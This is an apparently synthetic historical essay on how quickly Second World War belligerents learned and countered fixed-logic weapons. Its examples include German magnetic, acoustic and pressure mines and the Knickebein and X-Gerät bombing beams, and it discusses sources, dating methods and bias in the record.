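# How quickly fixed military countermeasure logic was learned and defeated in past wars

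## What is being timed, and which dates count

A countermeasure is any step one side takes to reduce the effect of an opponent's weapon or sensor. Many weapons and sensors of the past century, including sea mines, homing torpedoes, radars, guided missiles and air-defence systems, have used fixed logic. This is a built-in rule that determines how the system responds to what it senses, and nobody can change it during an engagement. An opponent who learns the rule can make the system respond wrongly until its owner changes the rule. Records from past wars allow estimates of how long opponents took to learn and defeat such rules, but the estimates vary greatly depending on which dates are used.

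### A mine that fires on a threshold

The simplest example is a mine on the sea bed that fires when the magnetic field around it changes by more than a set amount. A steel ship is a weak magnet, so the field changes as the ship passes. Hartmann's *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (1975) describes a needle-type mine in which clockwork adjusts a set of springs until they balance a magnetic needle against the local field. A ship upsets the balance, the needle closes a contact, and a battery fires the detonator. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy manual, notes that such a mechanism responds simply to the size of the change. *German Underwater Ordnance* (1945), a mine-disposal handbook, lists one German unit with a threshold of 10 to 20 milligauss, a few hundredths of the Earth's field.

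An opponent can defeat this rule by setting the mine off harmlessly or by keeping it from firing under a ship. To set it off, a tug can tow two floating cables of different lengths and pass a heavy current through the sea water between their ends. The current produces a field like that of a large ship, and the mine fires harmlessly behind the tug. To keep the mine from firing, a ship can carry coils whose current cancels most of its own field, which is called degaussing. The mine's owner usually responds by adding another rule, such as a ship counter, which prevents the mine from firing until a preset number of ships, real or simulated, has passed. The logic is still fixed, because minelayers could choose the count, or the magnetic polarity that would fire the mine, only before they laid it.

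Influence mines fire without contact, and the three influences in common use are magnetism, sound and water pressure. An acoustic mine fires when sound builds up at a set rate and reaches a set level. If the sound rises too fast, as it does in an explosion, the mine stops responding for a short time. If it rises too slowly, the mine does not fire. A pressure mine responds to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull.

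### Radars, seekers and jamming

A radar follows rules of the same sort, though they are harder to see. It measures range by the delay between its pulse and the echo. When it tracks a target automatically, its receiver opens only around the moment when the next echo is due, an interval called the range gate. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook, explains how a jammer on the target aircraft exploits this. The jammer first repeats each pulse at once, more strongly than the true echo, and the receiver adjusts its gain to the stronger signal. The jammer then delays each repeat slightly more than the last, and the gate follows the false pulse away from the aircraft. Because the flaw is in the automatic rule, a trained operator who switches to manual tracking can watch the two pulses separate and stay with the right one, although he tracks less smoothly than the automatic circuit.

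A seeker is the part of a missile, bomb or torpedo that senses the target and steers towards it. Many early radar seekers used conical scan, in which the antenna beam rotates around the estimated direction of the target. If the target is off centre, the echo grows stronger and weaker once per rotation. The seeker works out the size of the error from the depth of that variation, and the direction from its timing. Hyatt's *Fleet Air Defense*, a 1992 account of work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that a jammer corrupts this measurement, which is used for steering, by varying its own signal at or near the scan rate. Heat-homing seekers have an equivalent problem with flares.

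Noise jamming is a cruder method that transmits random noise to bury the echo, either on the radar's exact frequency or across a wide band. Chaff fills the air with false echoes from metal strips cut to about half the radar's wavelength. Aircraft, ships and submarines also carry search receivers, which warn their users of an enemy radar. The better models also record its frequency, pulse length and scan for later study.

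### Deceive, deny or avoid

All of these counters work by deceiving a system's logic, blocking its signal, or avoiding the system through tactics. Only deception needs full knowledge of the logic. A jammer that defeats conical scan has no effect on a radar that finds direction by another method, so its designer must know how the enemy radar tracks. A magnetic sweep likewise has to produce a field of the right polarity and strength.

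Denial requires less knowledge of the enemy device. According to the textbook, barrage jamming requires only a receiver that shows a radar is present, and degaussing helps against a magnetic mine even if nobody has measured its exact threshold. Avoidance requires even less knowledge, since a pilot who flies below the radar's horizon needs to know only where the radar is and roughly how far it reaches. But avoidance can also mean giving up more. Hartmann points out that a fleet that stays in port to escape a minefield has accepted a complete blockade.

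Counters often mix the methods. Chaff can hide aircraft when dropped in a continuous corridor, or imitate them when dropped in separate bundles. Slowing a ship is a tactic, but it works against a pressure mine by weakening the signal. The distinction matters for timing because a sudden fall in a weapon's results may come from denial or avoidance, which would not show that anyone had learned the rule.

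### The sequence of dates

Seven events mark the life of a piece of fixed logic. The table defines them and gives each a date for an invented mine.

| Event | What it marks | Invented date | Months from first combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding | The system enters service | 1 January, year 1 | −24 |
| First combat use | First use against the enemy | 1 January, year 3 | 0 |
| Recognition | The opponent knows what kind of system it faces | 10 January, year 3 | 0.3 |
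| Understanding | The opponent can state the rule | 1 March, year 3 | 2 |
| First counter | One ship or aircraft uses a counter in action | 1 April, year 3 | 3 |
| Effective exploitation | A counter based on the logic is in wide enough use to cut results measurably | 1 October, year 3 | 9 |
| Owner's change | A changed version is in service | 1 April, year 4 | 15 |

The exploitation lag runs from first combat use to effective exploitation, here nine months. The exploitation window runs from effective exploitation until the owner changes the logic or withdraws the system, here six months. The update interval runs from first combat use, or from the last change, until a changed version is in service, here fifteen months. For the first version of a system, the window is the update interval minus the lag. If the owner changed the rule every eight months, this opponent would have no window, provided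 that each change made the opponent start over.

Other choices of start and end dates give very different times for the same mine. It took 33 months from fielding to effective exploitation, three months from first combat use to the first counter, and one month from understanding the mine to the first counter. A historian could quote any of these as the time it took to defeat the mine.

Writers on the subject start timing at different points. *Countermeasures* describes an inevitable delay between when the enemy is certain that a technique is in use and when he has a counter in operation. Hyatt measures from when a threat is observed to when a counter can reach the field. Both measures start at or near recognition, and in the invented case would give 81 days to the first counter. The exploitation lag starts earlier because the owner's advantage begins with the first surprise, and it ends later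 because one fitted ship does not protect a fleet.

The date a weapon is fielded is a poor point from which to start timing, since an opponent may have no way to observe a weapon in a depot. Development can also begin long before use. German experiments with magnetic mines began in 1923, according to the U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe's *German Induction Mine Units* (1945), sixteen years before the mines were used in war. Commanders may also hold back a finished weapon. Hartmann writes that the United States withheld its pressure mine until very late in the Second World War for fear that the enemy would copy it, and laid it in quantity only after Germany had used a similar device.

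Timing from first combat use also has a weakness, because an opponent may already know the rule. Hyatt advises designers to assume that journals, trade and field tests will have revealed a system's main characteristics well before it enters service. If so, the opponent understands the system before its first combat use, and a short lag after that use reflects years of earlier work.

Some lags have no end date. If the invented war had stopped on 1 July of year 3, the record would show only that the mine had gone at least six months without an effective counter. This is a censored case, and entering it as a six-month lag would make the mine look weaker than it was.

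### How an opponent learns the rule

Technical intelligence comes from captured or recovered equipment, which an engineer can take apart to measure what sets it off. The Australian War Memorial holds a German magnetic firing unit that Lieutenant Hugh Syme collected while making mines safe. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted messages or from radar and control signals, and shows how a system behaves from outside. But *Countermeasures* warns that listening to a monopulse radar, which can take a target's direction from a single pulse, does not reveal how it tracks.

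Prisoners can explain settings and intentions that cannot be learned from a specimen. The U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe's *German Mine Clocks, Period Delay Mechanisms, Sterilizers and Associated Devices* is based on interrogations of prisoners and scientists and on captured documents. Probing means provoking a system, for instance by flying towards a radar, and recording the response.

A country's own research on similar devices can supply much of what it needs to counter an enemy's device before fighting begins. The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines* traces British magnetic mines back to the First World War and describes the studies of ships' magnetism that degaussing later built on. Such knowledge only partly applies to the enemy's device. The British mine responded to the horizontal component of a ship's magnetic field, whereas all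 the German magnetic units in *German Underwater Ordnance* responded to the vertical component.

### What each kind of record can date

An examination report can date when a specimen was recovered and when someone understood it, but it is weak evidence of when the enemy introduced the device. The Allied mark numbers in *German Underwater Ordnance* follow the order of recovery, with little regard to design, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a later unit. The handbook's account of one acoustic unit is based on a single specimen, and its account of one magnetic unit is based on two. The sample is also skewed because some German mines carried traps that fired when a disposal officer opened the tail door or let light reach a photoelectric cell, and a mine that exploded during examination left little to study.

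Intelligence files show what analysts believed and when, so they are the best source for dating recognition. They are much weaker evidence of whether the counter that followed worked. Postwar files can also describe systems that were never used in combat, which leaves no first use from which to measure a lag. For example, the U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe's *German JDA 105 Mine Unit* (1945) describes a combined induction, pressure and acoustic unit that was on the verge of production when the war in Europe ended. The description is based on documents, without a captured sample.

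The date of a trial records when a counter worked or failed under controlled conditions. Hyatt reports tests of a monopulse version of Talos, a US Navy air-defence missile, against new jamming techniques based on detailed knowledge of the missile. Talos performed better against jamming targets than against silent ones, because the jammer served as a beacon. An enemy would have known less about the missile and would still have had to build and fit the jammers, so a trial like this shows what is possible but not when it would happen in combat.

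Monthly statistics can show effective exploitation as a change in the trend of sinkings or hits. They can date it only to the month, and weather, numbers and tactics change in the same months. Sometimes the figures for before or after are missing. Hartmann discusses an attempt to assess the North Sea barrage, a First World War field of more than 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. The assessment gives the barrage's cost, $79.4 million, and the value of shipping lost to submarines beforehand, over $70 million a month, but not how much losses fell afterwards.

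Loss records can date an effect to a single night. On 24–25 July 1943, 791 British bombers dropped chaff over Hamburg, and the USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989) reports that the loss rate fell from 5.4 to 1.5 per cent. For 791 aircraft, that means about 12 losses instead of about 43. The difference is too large to be luck, although one raid on one city is a narrow base for a general rate. Loss records are least informative about causes, because the crews who could have explained what hit them are often dead or captured.

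Press and official statements are the least reliable sources for dates. Hyatt writes that the Laboratory, his employer, devised a combination of jamming and manoeuvre that cut the effectiveness of a North Vietnamese missile system to near zero, but he gives no dates or counts. Wartime statements may also be deliberately false. According to the USAF Test Pilot School's rather loose account of the German bombing beams of 1940, the British press attributed stray bombs to evasive flying so that the Germans would not learn that their beams no longer worked.

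### Why famous cases run fast

General histories retell a biased sample of countermeasure cases. Quick counters are overrepresented because they make a story with a discovery, a hero and a result. The standard example is the defeat of the German magnetic mine of 1939. Slow counters are recorded mainly in committee papers, and a system that nobody defeated leaves no event to describe. Secrecy also distorts the sample, but the direction is harder to judge because governments hide both counters that still work and weapons that have not yet been countered.

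This bias can be large. Suppose ten systems enter a 36-month war. Opponents defeat four of them in three months each and two in eighteen months each, and the other four survive to the end. A book about only the four quick defeats would suggest a typical lag of three months, but the median for all ten systems is eighteen months.

Some less famous cases were slow. The USAF Test Pilot School describes the history of aircraft countermeasures as largely one of crash programmes that lagged well behind the air defences they were meant to beat. The pressure mine went into combat in 1944, and some four decades later *Countermeasures* still reported no known acceptable way to sweep it. Ships could only slow down, and a large ship might have to go so slowly that it needed tugs to steer.

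## Reports on recovered sea mines: magnetic, acoustic and pressure

Three German sea mines show how the time needed to understand a firing rule compared with the time needed to protect ships from it. Germany first used the magnetic mine in 1939, the acoustic mine in 1940 and the pressure mine in 1944, and each time British specialists had a specimen within three months. They had a magnetic sweep working in quantity after seven to ten months, and an acoustic sweep in wide use after about three. They never found a satisfactory sweep for the pressure mine, although they recovered two examples eleven days after its first use.

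### The magnetic mine before anyone had a specimen

According to Stanley's *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (2020), German U-boats began laying mines off the British east coast on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Germany laid both contact and magnetic mines in this campaign, so the first magnetic mine may have been laid that day or some days later.

The Navy took between two weeks and a month to recognise the type, depending on the account. HyperWar's *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a transcribed chapter of the British official history, dates the first suspicions to the first week of the war. Confirmation came on 16 September, when an underwater explosion damaged the steamer City of Paris without piercing her hull. A contact mine tears a hole where it touches, but Simpson's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines* describes damaged ships reaching harbour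 with cracked plates and burst rivets, which pointed to a large explosion some distance away. Stanley dates certainty to 3 and 4 October, when two ships sank off Swansea in waters that minesweepers had repeatedly cleared of moored mines.

The first successful counter came before anyone understood the mine. On 20 October an improvised sweep exploded one harmlessly, almost five weeks before the Navy had a specimen. Such successes were rare, and they did little for shipping. The official history gives these losses to mines:

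| Period | Merchant ships sunk | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 1939 | 19 | 59,027 |
| November 1939 | 27 | 120,958 |
| December 1939 | 33 | 82,712 |
| Total | 79 | 262,697 |

The figures cover contact mines as well as magnetic ones, and include Allied ships and neutral ships under British control, but they are still a useful check on popular accounts. Stanley writes that Britain was losing four or five merchant ships a day in this period, but 27 ships in November is fewer than one a day. Simpson's total of more than 200,000 tons for October and November exceeds the official total for the first three months of war.

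Germany did this damage with very few magnetic mines. It had made about 1,500 by the outbreak of war and laid 470 in the first three months.

### The recovery at Shoeburyness

At about ten in the evening of 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness on the Thames Estuary saw an aircraft drop an object into shallow water. *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a wartime British account, reports that Lieutenant-Commanders John Ouvry and Roger Lewis of HMS Vernon, the Navy's torpedo and mining school at Portsmouth, examined the mine by torchlight at low water. They photographed it and took an impression of one fitting so that a workshop could make a non-magnetic spanner. When the tide uncovered the mine again in the early afternoon of the 23rd, Ouvry removed the detonators, and by four o'clock the mine was safe. It reached Portsmouth on the 24th, and twelve hours later the Admiralty had an explanation of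 how it worked.

Other accounts differ by a day. According to a caption at the Australian War Memorial, the aircraft dropped the mine on the evening of the 23rd. *Magnetic Mines No Terror to British*, a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers, dates the capture to the night of the 24th. The official history dates the recovery to 23 November, which agrees with the hourly account.

The mine was easier to find because its delicate firing unit had to be dropped slowly, by parachute. Wadlow (2019), in *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Naval Mining*, a paper he first presented in 1948, explains that the early German units needed parachutes 24 feet across, which slowed the mine to about 75 feet per second, while British mines fell about three times as fast. Observers on the east coast had already noticed objects like kit-bags hanging from parachutes.

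Luck also helped. Simpson writes that the aircraft's crew failed to remove a copper strip, which left an anti-recovery device inactive. But even without the Shoeburyness mine, the answer would probably have come only weeks later. A second mine lay 300 yards away, and on 2 March 1940 Waikato Times' *Magnetic Mines* (1940) reported that the Navy had recovered a considerable number intact.

The physicist Albert Wood and two assistants dismantled the firing unit, a balanced needle of the type described earlier. It hung in gimbals to keep it level, and a clock started by water pressure kept the firing circuit disconnected for 24 minutes. The needle responded to the vertical magnetic field, where British mines used the horizontal, and fired only when the field changed in one direction. Ships built in the northern hemisphere have their north magnetic pole downwards, and the needle responded to that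 polarity. It also responded to the size of the change, while the British mine responded to the rate, so a sweep designed for British mines might have passed over German ones without firing them.

The specimen also showed how strong a field had to be, and how long it had to last, to fire the mine, according to the report in Utah Digital Newspapers. Sweep designers needed these values. The polarity determined the direction of the sweep current, the strength determined its size, and the duration determined the length of each pulse. The Australian caption calls the unit an induction device, which would have responded to the field's rate of change and required a different pulse. The official history and Wadlow's photograph of the German needle unit contradict the caption.

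The government kept these findings from the public. On 6 December, the Admiralty's spokesman told the House of Commons that it would be better not to publish technical details of the mines (Hansard, 1939). Newspapers from that month are therefore no guide to what the Navy knew.

### From a known rule to protected ships

The first countermeasure was degaussing, and Simpson reports that the Navy fitted a coil to the cruiser Manchester within days of the recovery. On 4 December the battleship Nelson set off a magnetic mine, and six days later the Admiralty ordered coils for every naval and merchant ship. Many small coastal vessels lacked the electrical power for a coil, so dockyards "wiped" them with a cable carrying a heavy current, which removed most of their magnetism for up to six months. In five months the Navy wiped about 1,000 ships and fitted coils to 2,000 others. At one point the work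 used 1,200 miles of cable a week.

Degaussing reduced the distance at which a ship would set off a mine, but it left the mine in the channel. According to the official history, degaussing could not make ships immune.

Sweeping took longer, partly because the exploding mines sank or damaged the early sweeps. Tugs towed an electromagnet on a barge, and the first explosion sank the barge. The converted collier Borde carried a magnet of about 450 tons in her bow and exploded a mine 40 yards ahead on 4 January 1940. After exploding four more, she went back to Chatham for repairs. A Wellington bomber with a coil about 50 feet across exploded its first mine on 8 January, but it swept a narrow path that nobody could mark for ships to follow.

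The Double-L sweep, which used the pair of towed cables described earlier, was the design that lasted. Two wooden ships steamed 200 yards apart, and their combined pulses covered ten acres of sea bed at a time, at a safe distance behind them. Simpson dates the first mine it swept to 10 February 1940. In March the Navy decided to fit the sweep to every vessel able to use it.

If Simpson's and Stanley's counts are both right, the Double-L sweep began to clear mines in large numbers in May and June. Simpson gives 74 mines swept by March and 300 by the end of June. Stanley gives 91 magnetic mines swept by all methods in British waters by the end of April. The Navy's total had reached 697 by 16 October.

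Shipping losses give a much less certain date. Stanley puts losses in January 1940 at 90,000 tonnes, no lower than in December. He also counts 133 ships lost by the end of April. Subtracting the official 79 for 1939 leaves 54 for the first four months of 1940, a fall of about a third. But the two sources may not count the same ships, and both include losses to contact mines. Some of the fall would also have happened without a sweep, because German stocks of magnetic mines had run low in December and the Navy had stopped night traffic in the Thames approaches from 21 November, which brought immediate relief there.

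The best estimate for effective exploitation is therefore between the end of March and the end of June 1940, seven to ten months after the mine was first used in combat. Churchill told Parliament on 20 August that the magnetic mine had been "effectively mastered", so that is a plausible latest date. The Navy took 82 days to get the mine to Portsmouth and understand its rule, between a quarter and two-fifths of the total time. It took another 78 days to explode a mine with the Double-L sweep, and a further seven to twenty weeks to build, fit and use the sweep in quantity.

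### How much earlier British work helped

British research on magnetic mines was more than twenty years old when the war began. According to the official history, Britain laid some in the mouth of the Scheldt and off Zeebrugge in 1918, without much success. Wadlow, an engineer in the naval scientific service, writes that British designs of that period never entered service. The official history is more likely to be right, because it names the places and the wartime account also describes British magnetic mines off Belgium.

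The Navy also had a clear warning from its own final report on mine clearance, which in September 1919 called for consistent experiments on ways to destroy magnetic and acoustic mines. The first trials of a magnetic sweep did not take place until July 1939, when a clumsy rig worked reasonably well against British mines. That year the Admiralty cut a mine destructor ship from its budget as "unwarranted expenditure". When war broke out, no minesweeper in service could deal with a magnetic mine.

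This research saved time because Vernon's specialists knew what kind of mechanism to expect and already understood the magnetism of ships. The official history says that production of a sweep could start as soon as the Navy knew what influence fired the German mine. Less than three months after obtaining the specimen, the British exploded the first mine with the Double-L sweep. According to the wartime account, Hans Langsdorff, the German captain of the Graf Spee, had told a prisoner that the British would have to start where Germany had begun eight years earlier.

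Earlier research was still no substitute for a recovered mine. The improvised sweep of 20 October shows that trial and error could fire a German mine. But when a sweep set off nothing, its crew could not tell whether the channel was clear or the sweep was producing the wrong field. Once crews knew the mine's firing rule, they could have some confidence that a channel was clear if nothing exploded.

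### German changes to the magnetic mine

Germany first changed the mines' polarity. Stanley dates mines of both polarities to May 1940, eight months after first use. A reversed mine responded to a south pole below the ship, so it could sink ships built in the southern hemisphere and, according to a footnote in HyperWar's chapter, northern ships whose coils had overcorrected their magnetism. Sweepers could still fire it by reversing the current, which required no new invention, but they now had to sweep a mixed field twice.

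By the definitions used here, the original mine had an exploitation window of at most one month. If the later date for effective exploitation is right, Germany changed the mine before the sweep was fully effective, so there was no window. The change achieved much less than so short a window suggests, because the British did not have to start again. Their count of magnetic mines swept more than doubled between June and October.

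Ship counters and delayed arming were harder to deal with. In August 1940 mines exploded in the Bristol Channel, although nobody had seen Germany lay any there. The destructor ship Bushwood then swept Swansea Bay for four days and exploded six mines on a single lap, which confirmed that the mines were ignoring early passes or arming late. Stanley dates these devices to August 1940 in one passage and to the beginning of 1941 in another. The August date is better supported because he ties it to a named ship and place. The later date may refer to wider use.

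The Navy could respond at once, but only by sweeping more. If a counter makes a mine ignore the first five passes, a sweeper has to cover the channel six times, or twelve if the field contains mines of both polarities. If arming is delayed, the sweepers have to return on later days, because no number of passes will explode a mine that is not yet armed. There is no date on which these changes were defeated, and they added to the work of clearing every channel for the rest of the war.

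In 1941 Germany made its mines more sensitive, so that they worked in deeper water, and combined magnetic and acoustic firing in one unit. Stanley notes that degaussed ships were still at risk from the combined mines. By then the British were receiving wooden motor minesweepers that could use both magnetic and acoustic sweeps, and they eventually built more than 400. Stanley gives no date by which these had the combined mine under control. At the end of the war, the last German magnetic types were worryingly hard to fire with the Double-L sweep. Germany surrendered before the Navy had a proven answer, so the time needed to defeat them is unknown.

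### The acoustic mine of 1940

The acoustic mine appeared in the Thames Estuary in October 1940. Crews noticed that fast ships set off mines after slower ships had passed over them safely. Observers also saw minelaying aircraft cut their engines before the drop, and some mines exploded in the air just as the engines restarted. From these observations, the Navy worked out that the trigger was acoustic before it had a specimen. In one week in mid-October, it blamed the new mine for ten of twelve casualties, six of them sinkings.

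The first countermeasures were crude. Ships in less than 20 fathoms of water had orders to stay below nine knots, which made them quieter but left them exposed to submarines and aircraft for longer. Some towed noisemakers made from pipes, forerunners of devices later used against the German acoustic torpedo. In late October an intact mine came ashore at the mouth of the River Ogmore in south Wales. The Navy used it to develop a sweep built around the Kango hammer, a vibrating power tool that sweepers carried in the bow or over the side. Stanley writes that the Navy was fitting the sweep widely before the end of the year.

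That means a countermeasure was in wide use within three months, less than half the time it took for the magnetic mine. The Navy was probably faster because it already had a fleet and an organisation for sweeping influence mines, and because a commercial tool could make the noise. Earlier knowledge cannot explain the difference. Britain had a magnetic mine ready for production in 1939 but, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, no mines with an acoustic trigger until 1942.

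Acoustic sweeps may have been widely used before they were fully effective. In December the trawler Courtier set off four acoustic mines in quick succession, and the last broke the legs of four crewmen. The steamer Victoria had already survived eight or nine explosions when another on 27 December left her needing a tow. A sweep that sets off mines close enough to disable the sweeper is only partly effective. Without monthly figures for losses to acoustic mines alone, the date of any fall in those losses remains unknown.

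### The pressure mine of 1944

Britain and Germany had both developed pressure mines by 1943, and both held them back for fear that the enemy would copy them. Captain Chris O'Flaherty's *Naval Minewarfare*, excerpted alongside Stanley's history, gives the dates for the German mine. Hitler was first briefed on it on 10 September 1943 and reserved it for defence. Aircraft first laid it off Normandy on 11 June 1944, five days after the Allied landings, from a stock of 400 at Le Mans. On 22 June the Allies recovered two near the shore at Luc-sur-Mer and flew them to England, where scientists took them apart.

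The pressure mine's firing rule was simple, but knowing it did not give minesweepers a way to clear the mine. A small vessel can use a cable to imitate a large ship's magnetic field and a hammer to imitate its noise, both at a distance. To imitate the fall in pressure beneath a ship, a sweep has to displace about as much water as the ship does, which makes it large enough to be a target itself.

The Allies relied on slowing down instead. The fall in pressure grows roughly with the square of a ship's speed, so halving the speed cuts it to about a quarter. Commanders ordered safe speeds once they recognised the threat, and used the specimens to refine the limits. This counter was based on the mine's logic and probably saved ships. It also helped the enemy, because the suspected presence of pressure mines slowed the build-up of forces ashore. Judged by sinkings alone, the Allies may have had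 an effective counter within weeks. However, they had still not solved the problem of sweeping the mine when the war in Europe ended, almost eleven months after its first use, so it is a censored case.

German caution limited the mine's results more than any British device did. O'Flaherty judges that Germany used too few mines, too slowly and too thinly. On 24 June, two days after the recovery at Luc-sur-Mer, an order from Hitler still banned the mine from the Cherbourg area in case the enemy learned its firing circuit. Earlier German minefields in the Channel had also failed by the time of the invasion in June, because Germany had set fixed timers to make many of the mines harmless in late May. The loss of those fields did not depend on the Allies knowing about the timers.

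### British and American minelaying

British mining of German waters shows how much a country can gain by changing its mines, even against a well-prepared opponent. Simpson writes that Germany had a towed-magnet sweep and a mine destructor ship before Britain began its air-laid campaign. Yet according to a British official analysis quoted by O'Flaherty, mining was the most successful form of attack in the naval war in north-west Europe. The analysis describes a cycle in which the Germans recovered, analysed and swept British mines, and the British then improved the mines and laid them again.

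British mines were easier to change quickly because their designers had left room around the firing mechanism for extra shock-absorbing material, which proved unnecessary. The Engineer reported in 1945 that this space allowed Britain to add new circuits without redesigning the casing. NavWeaps dates the first use of an acoustic trigger to autumn 1942 and of a combined acoustic and magnetic trigger to April 1943. Fitting a new trigger in an existing case should take less time than designing a new mine, although British success also came partly from the very large number of mines laid.

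The American mining of Japan in 1945 had a larger reported effect. *America's Use of Sea Mines* (Duncan, 1962) claims that it practically put the country on a starvation basis. Duncan had spent most of his career developing mines for the US Navy, and American submarines and aircraft were attacking the same shipping, so the share due to mines is open to argument. The campaign's mining officer and his staff chose the types of mine and had them modified when necessary, so Japanese sweepers faced several firing rules, some of which could change. Japan surrendered about five months after the campaign began. Even if it had no effective sweep by then, that would show only that developing one took at least five months, and Britain had needed longer than that against a single type of magnetic mine.

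### Dates of understanding and dates of effect

For the three German mines, faster recovery did not reliably lead to a faster counter. The table measures all times from first combat use.

| | Magnetic, September 1939 | Acoustic, October 1940 | Pressure, June 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type recognised | 2 to 4 weeks | About 2 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Specimen recovered | 81 days | About 4 weeks | 11 days |
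| Sweep in wide use | 7 to 10 months | Under 3 months | None after almost 11 months |

The British became much quicker at obtaining a specimen of a new mine, probably because they now knew what to look for and had trained people to recover it. How soon they could sweep for it depended more on how easily a small vessel could imitate a ship and how much equipment the Navy had to build.

Records of the Shoeburyness mine date its recovery and explanation almost to the hour, and even careless accounts differ by only a day or two. The date when countermeasures against it took effect is uncertain by three months, because it depends on how many sweeps the Navy had, how many mines Germany was laying and which type sank each ship. A historian who read only the report on the Luc-sur-Mer specimens might wrongly conclude that the Allies defeated the pressure mine within a few weeks.

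## Intelligence files on radio beams, guided bombs and night-fighter radar

A radio device has to transmit to work, so an opponent can begin studying it from a distance, whereas a mine reveals nothing until someone recovers one. In the Second World War this let the British prepare for two of Germany's three bombing beams before German bombers relied on them. But it did not always save time. The Allies took three months to jam a radio-controlled bomb and five to seven months to protect a significant number of ships from it. The RAF did not use chaff until fifteen months after the Chiefs of Staff first approved it.

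### Knickebein and the first jammers

Knickebein was a system for guiding bombers at night along a narrow radio beam. Alfred Price, a former RAF electronics officer, describes it in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). The transmitter sent Morse dots on one side of the beam and dashes on the other, and the pilot heard a steady note where they overlapped, in a lane 0.3 degrees wide. He followed the lane and dropped his bombs where a second beam crossed it. The aircraft could pick up the beam with the receiver it already carried for landing in bad weather.

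The best British source on the discovery is R. V. Jones, the Air Staff's scientific intelligence officer, whose 1947 lecture appears with notes in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document mentioning a radio system for blind bombing. In March, prisoners began to mention Knickebein by name. In June an intercepted message showed that Fliegerkorps IV's bombers could use it. These were all Heinkel 111s, and the British already knew their radios, so the beam had to be between 28 and 35 MHz. HistoryNet quotes a decrypted message that placed the "Cleves Knickebein" at a latitude and longitude in England.

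Jones also benefited from two mistakes. According to HistoryNet, he assumed that Knickebein was the same as the "X-Device", which was a separate system. He also misunderstood an airman's remark about the device and concluded that the Germans had disguised it as something else. That conclusion sent him back to the list of radios in a captured Heinkel, which led him to the landing receiver.

A leading expert on radio waves then told the government that such a beam could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. His opinion nearly stopped a flight to search for the beams. On the night of 21 June 1940, an RAF aircraft proved him wrong by finding them on the expected frequencies and in the expected place.

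Churchill ordered a jamming organisation, No. 80 Wing, which according to Price was ready exactly two months later. The heavy night raids began on 23 August according to the notes to Jones's lecture, or on 7 September according to a Penguin book timeline. On either date, the British had jammers by the time Germany began to depend on Knickebein. Even if a few crews used it to bomb in June, the first countermeasure came within about two months of its first use in combat.

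It is harder to establish whether the jammers worked. The first were hospital diathermy sets, which heat tissue with radio waves, adapted to transmit about 150 watts. A purpose-built jammer called Aspirin followed, which sent Morse dashes at 500 watts. Jones says there were enough jammers to upset the beams and that many bombs meant for London fell in open country. In a despatch published in The Gazette, a wartime commander credited No. 80 Wing with deflecting a great number of bombers.

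German bomber crews, however, told Price that they could usually hear Knickebein quite easily through the jamming. The physics supports them, because the jammers spread their power in all directions while Knickebein concentrated its 500 watts in a beam. Price thinks the jamming worked by showing the crews that the British knew where the beams were. Most then refused to fly along a beam over enemy territory, for fear that night fighters would be waiting there. The RAF had tried sending fighters to wait along the beams a few times, without success. On this account, Knickebein fell out of use because of the jammers, although their false dashes had deceived hardly anyone.

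### The wrong tone at Coventry

X-Gerät worked on the same principle at higher frequencies, between 66 and 75 MHz, which made it more accurate. The bomber flew along one beam and crossed three others on the way to the target. A clock measured its speed between the last two, and the equipment released the bombs automatically. Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had the training and equipment to use it.

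British intelligence learned of the system in autumn 1940 from decrypts and other sources. The first few jammers, called Bromide, entered service in mid-November. On the night of 14 November, thirteen aircraft from Kampfgruppe 100 led a large force to Coventry and marked the city with incendiaries. More than 500 people died. A Bromide jammer stood on the bombers' route but had no effect.

Price writes that the jammer was probably on the right radio frequency, but its dashes had an audible tone of 1,500 Hz, as in Knickebein, while X-Gerät used 2,000 Hz, so a filter in the German receiver could separate the two. According to the notes to Jones's lecture, the error came from a faulty measurement of the intercepted beams. Specialists discovered the error only when they analysed the radio equipment from a Kampfgruppe 100 aircraft that had crashed in England.

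How long the correction took depends on the date of that crash. The notes put it in late November, after the Coventry raid. The timeline from Penguin has a Heinkel with X-Gerät coming down on Chesil Beach on 6 November, eight days before the raid. The 6 November date is more specific and so more likely to be right, unless there were two crashes. If it is right, the British already had the receiver that showed the correct tone when Coventry was bombed, and the delay was in examining it.

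Other evidence reached the people who needed it late or not at all. Ghost Bombers, a detailed study of the raid, reports that Jones never saw the interrogators' report on a prisoner, Lieutenant Probst, who had talked about the coming attack. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park complained that they were not receiving the RAF's measurements of the beams, which could have helped them break the beam stations' cipher. The officer in charge of the RAF's listening service apparently thought outside information would contaminate the decrypts. The date on an intelligence report therefore shows when one office knew something, and the designer of a jammer may have learned it weeks later.

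Jones says the technical error made the jamming ineffective until almost the end of 1940, and that the British finally countered the new method in January 1941. That is seven to eleven weeks after Coventry, the first target the Germans attacked this way. No later raid on a British city caused such concentrated damage, so the conclusion seemed reasonable at the time.

Price accepted it too, until he attended a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100 and asked the radio operators about the jamming. None of them could remember hearing any. The officer who had set up the beams told him that Germany had expected jamming and had switched on decoy beams early for the British to find. The real beams usually came on only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. Memories after half a century are weak evidence, but Price then read the unit's own raid reports and found four occasions when jamming had been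 effective, one in December 1940, one in March 1941 and two in May.

Four occasions in six months do not amount to effective exploitation. Price attributes the weaker later raids mostly to other causes. Coventry had many timbered buildings and few guns, and the attackers had a clear sky and a full moon, so some crews doubted they had needed the markers. Kampfgruppe 100 usually had only about ten aircraft available, and its incendiaries fell inaccurately. Most of the German bomber force left for the Soviet Union in June 1941. If Price is right, X-Gerät is close to a censored case, with a lag of at least seven months from Coventry.

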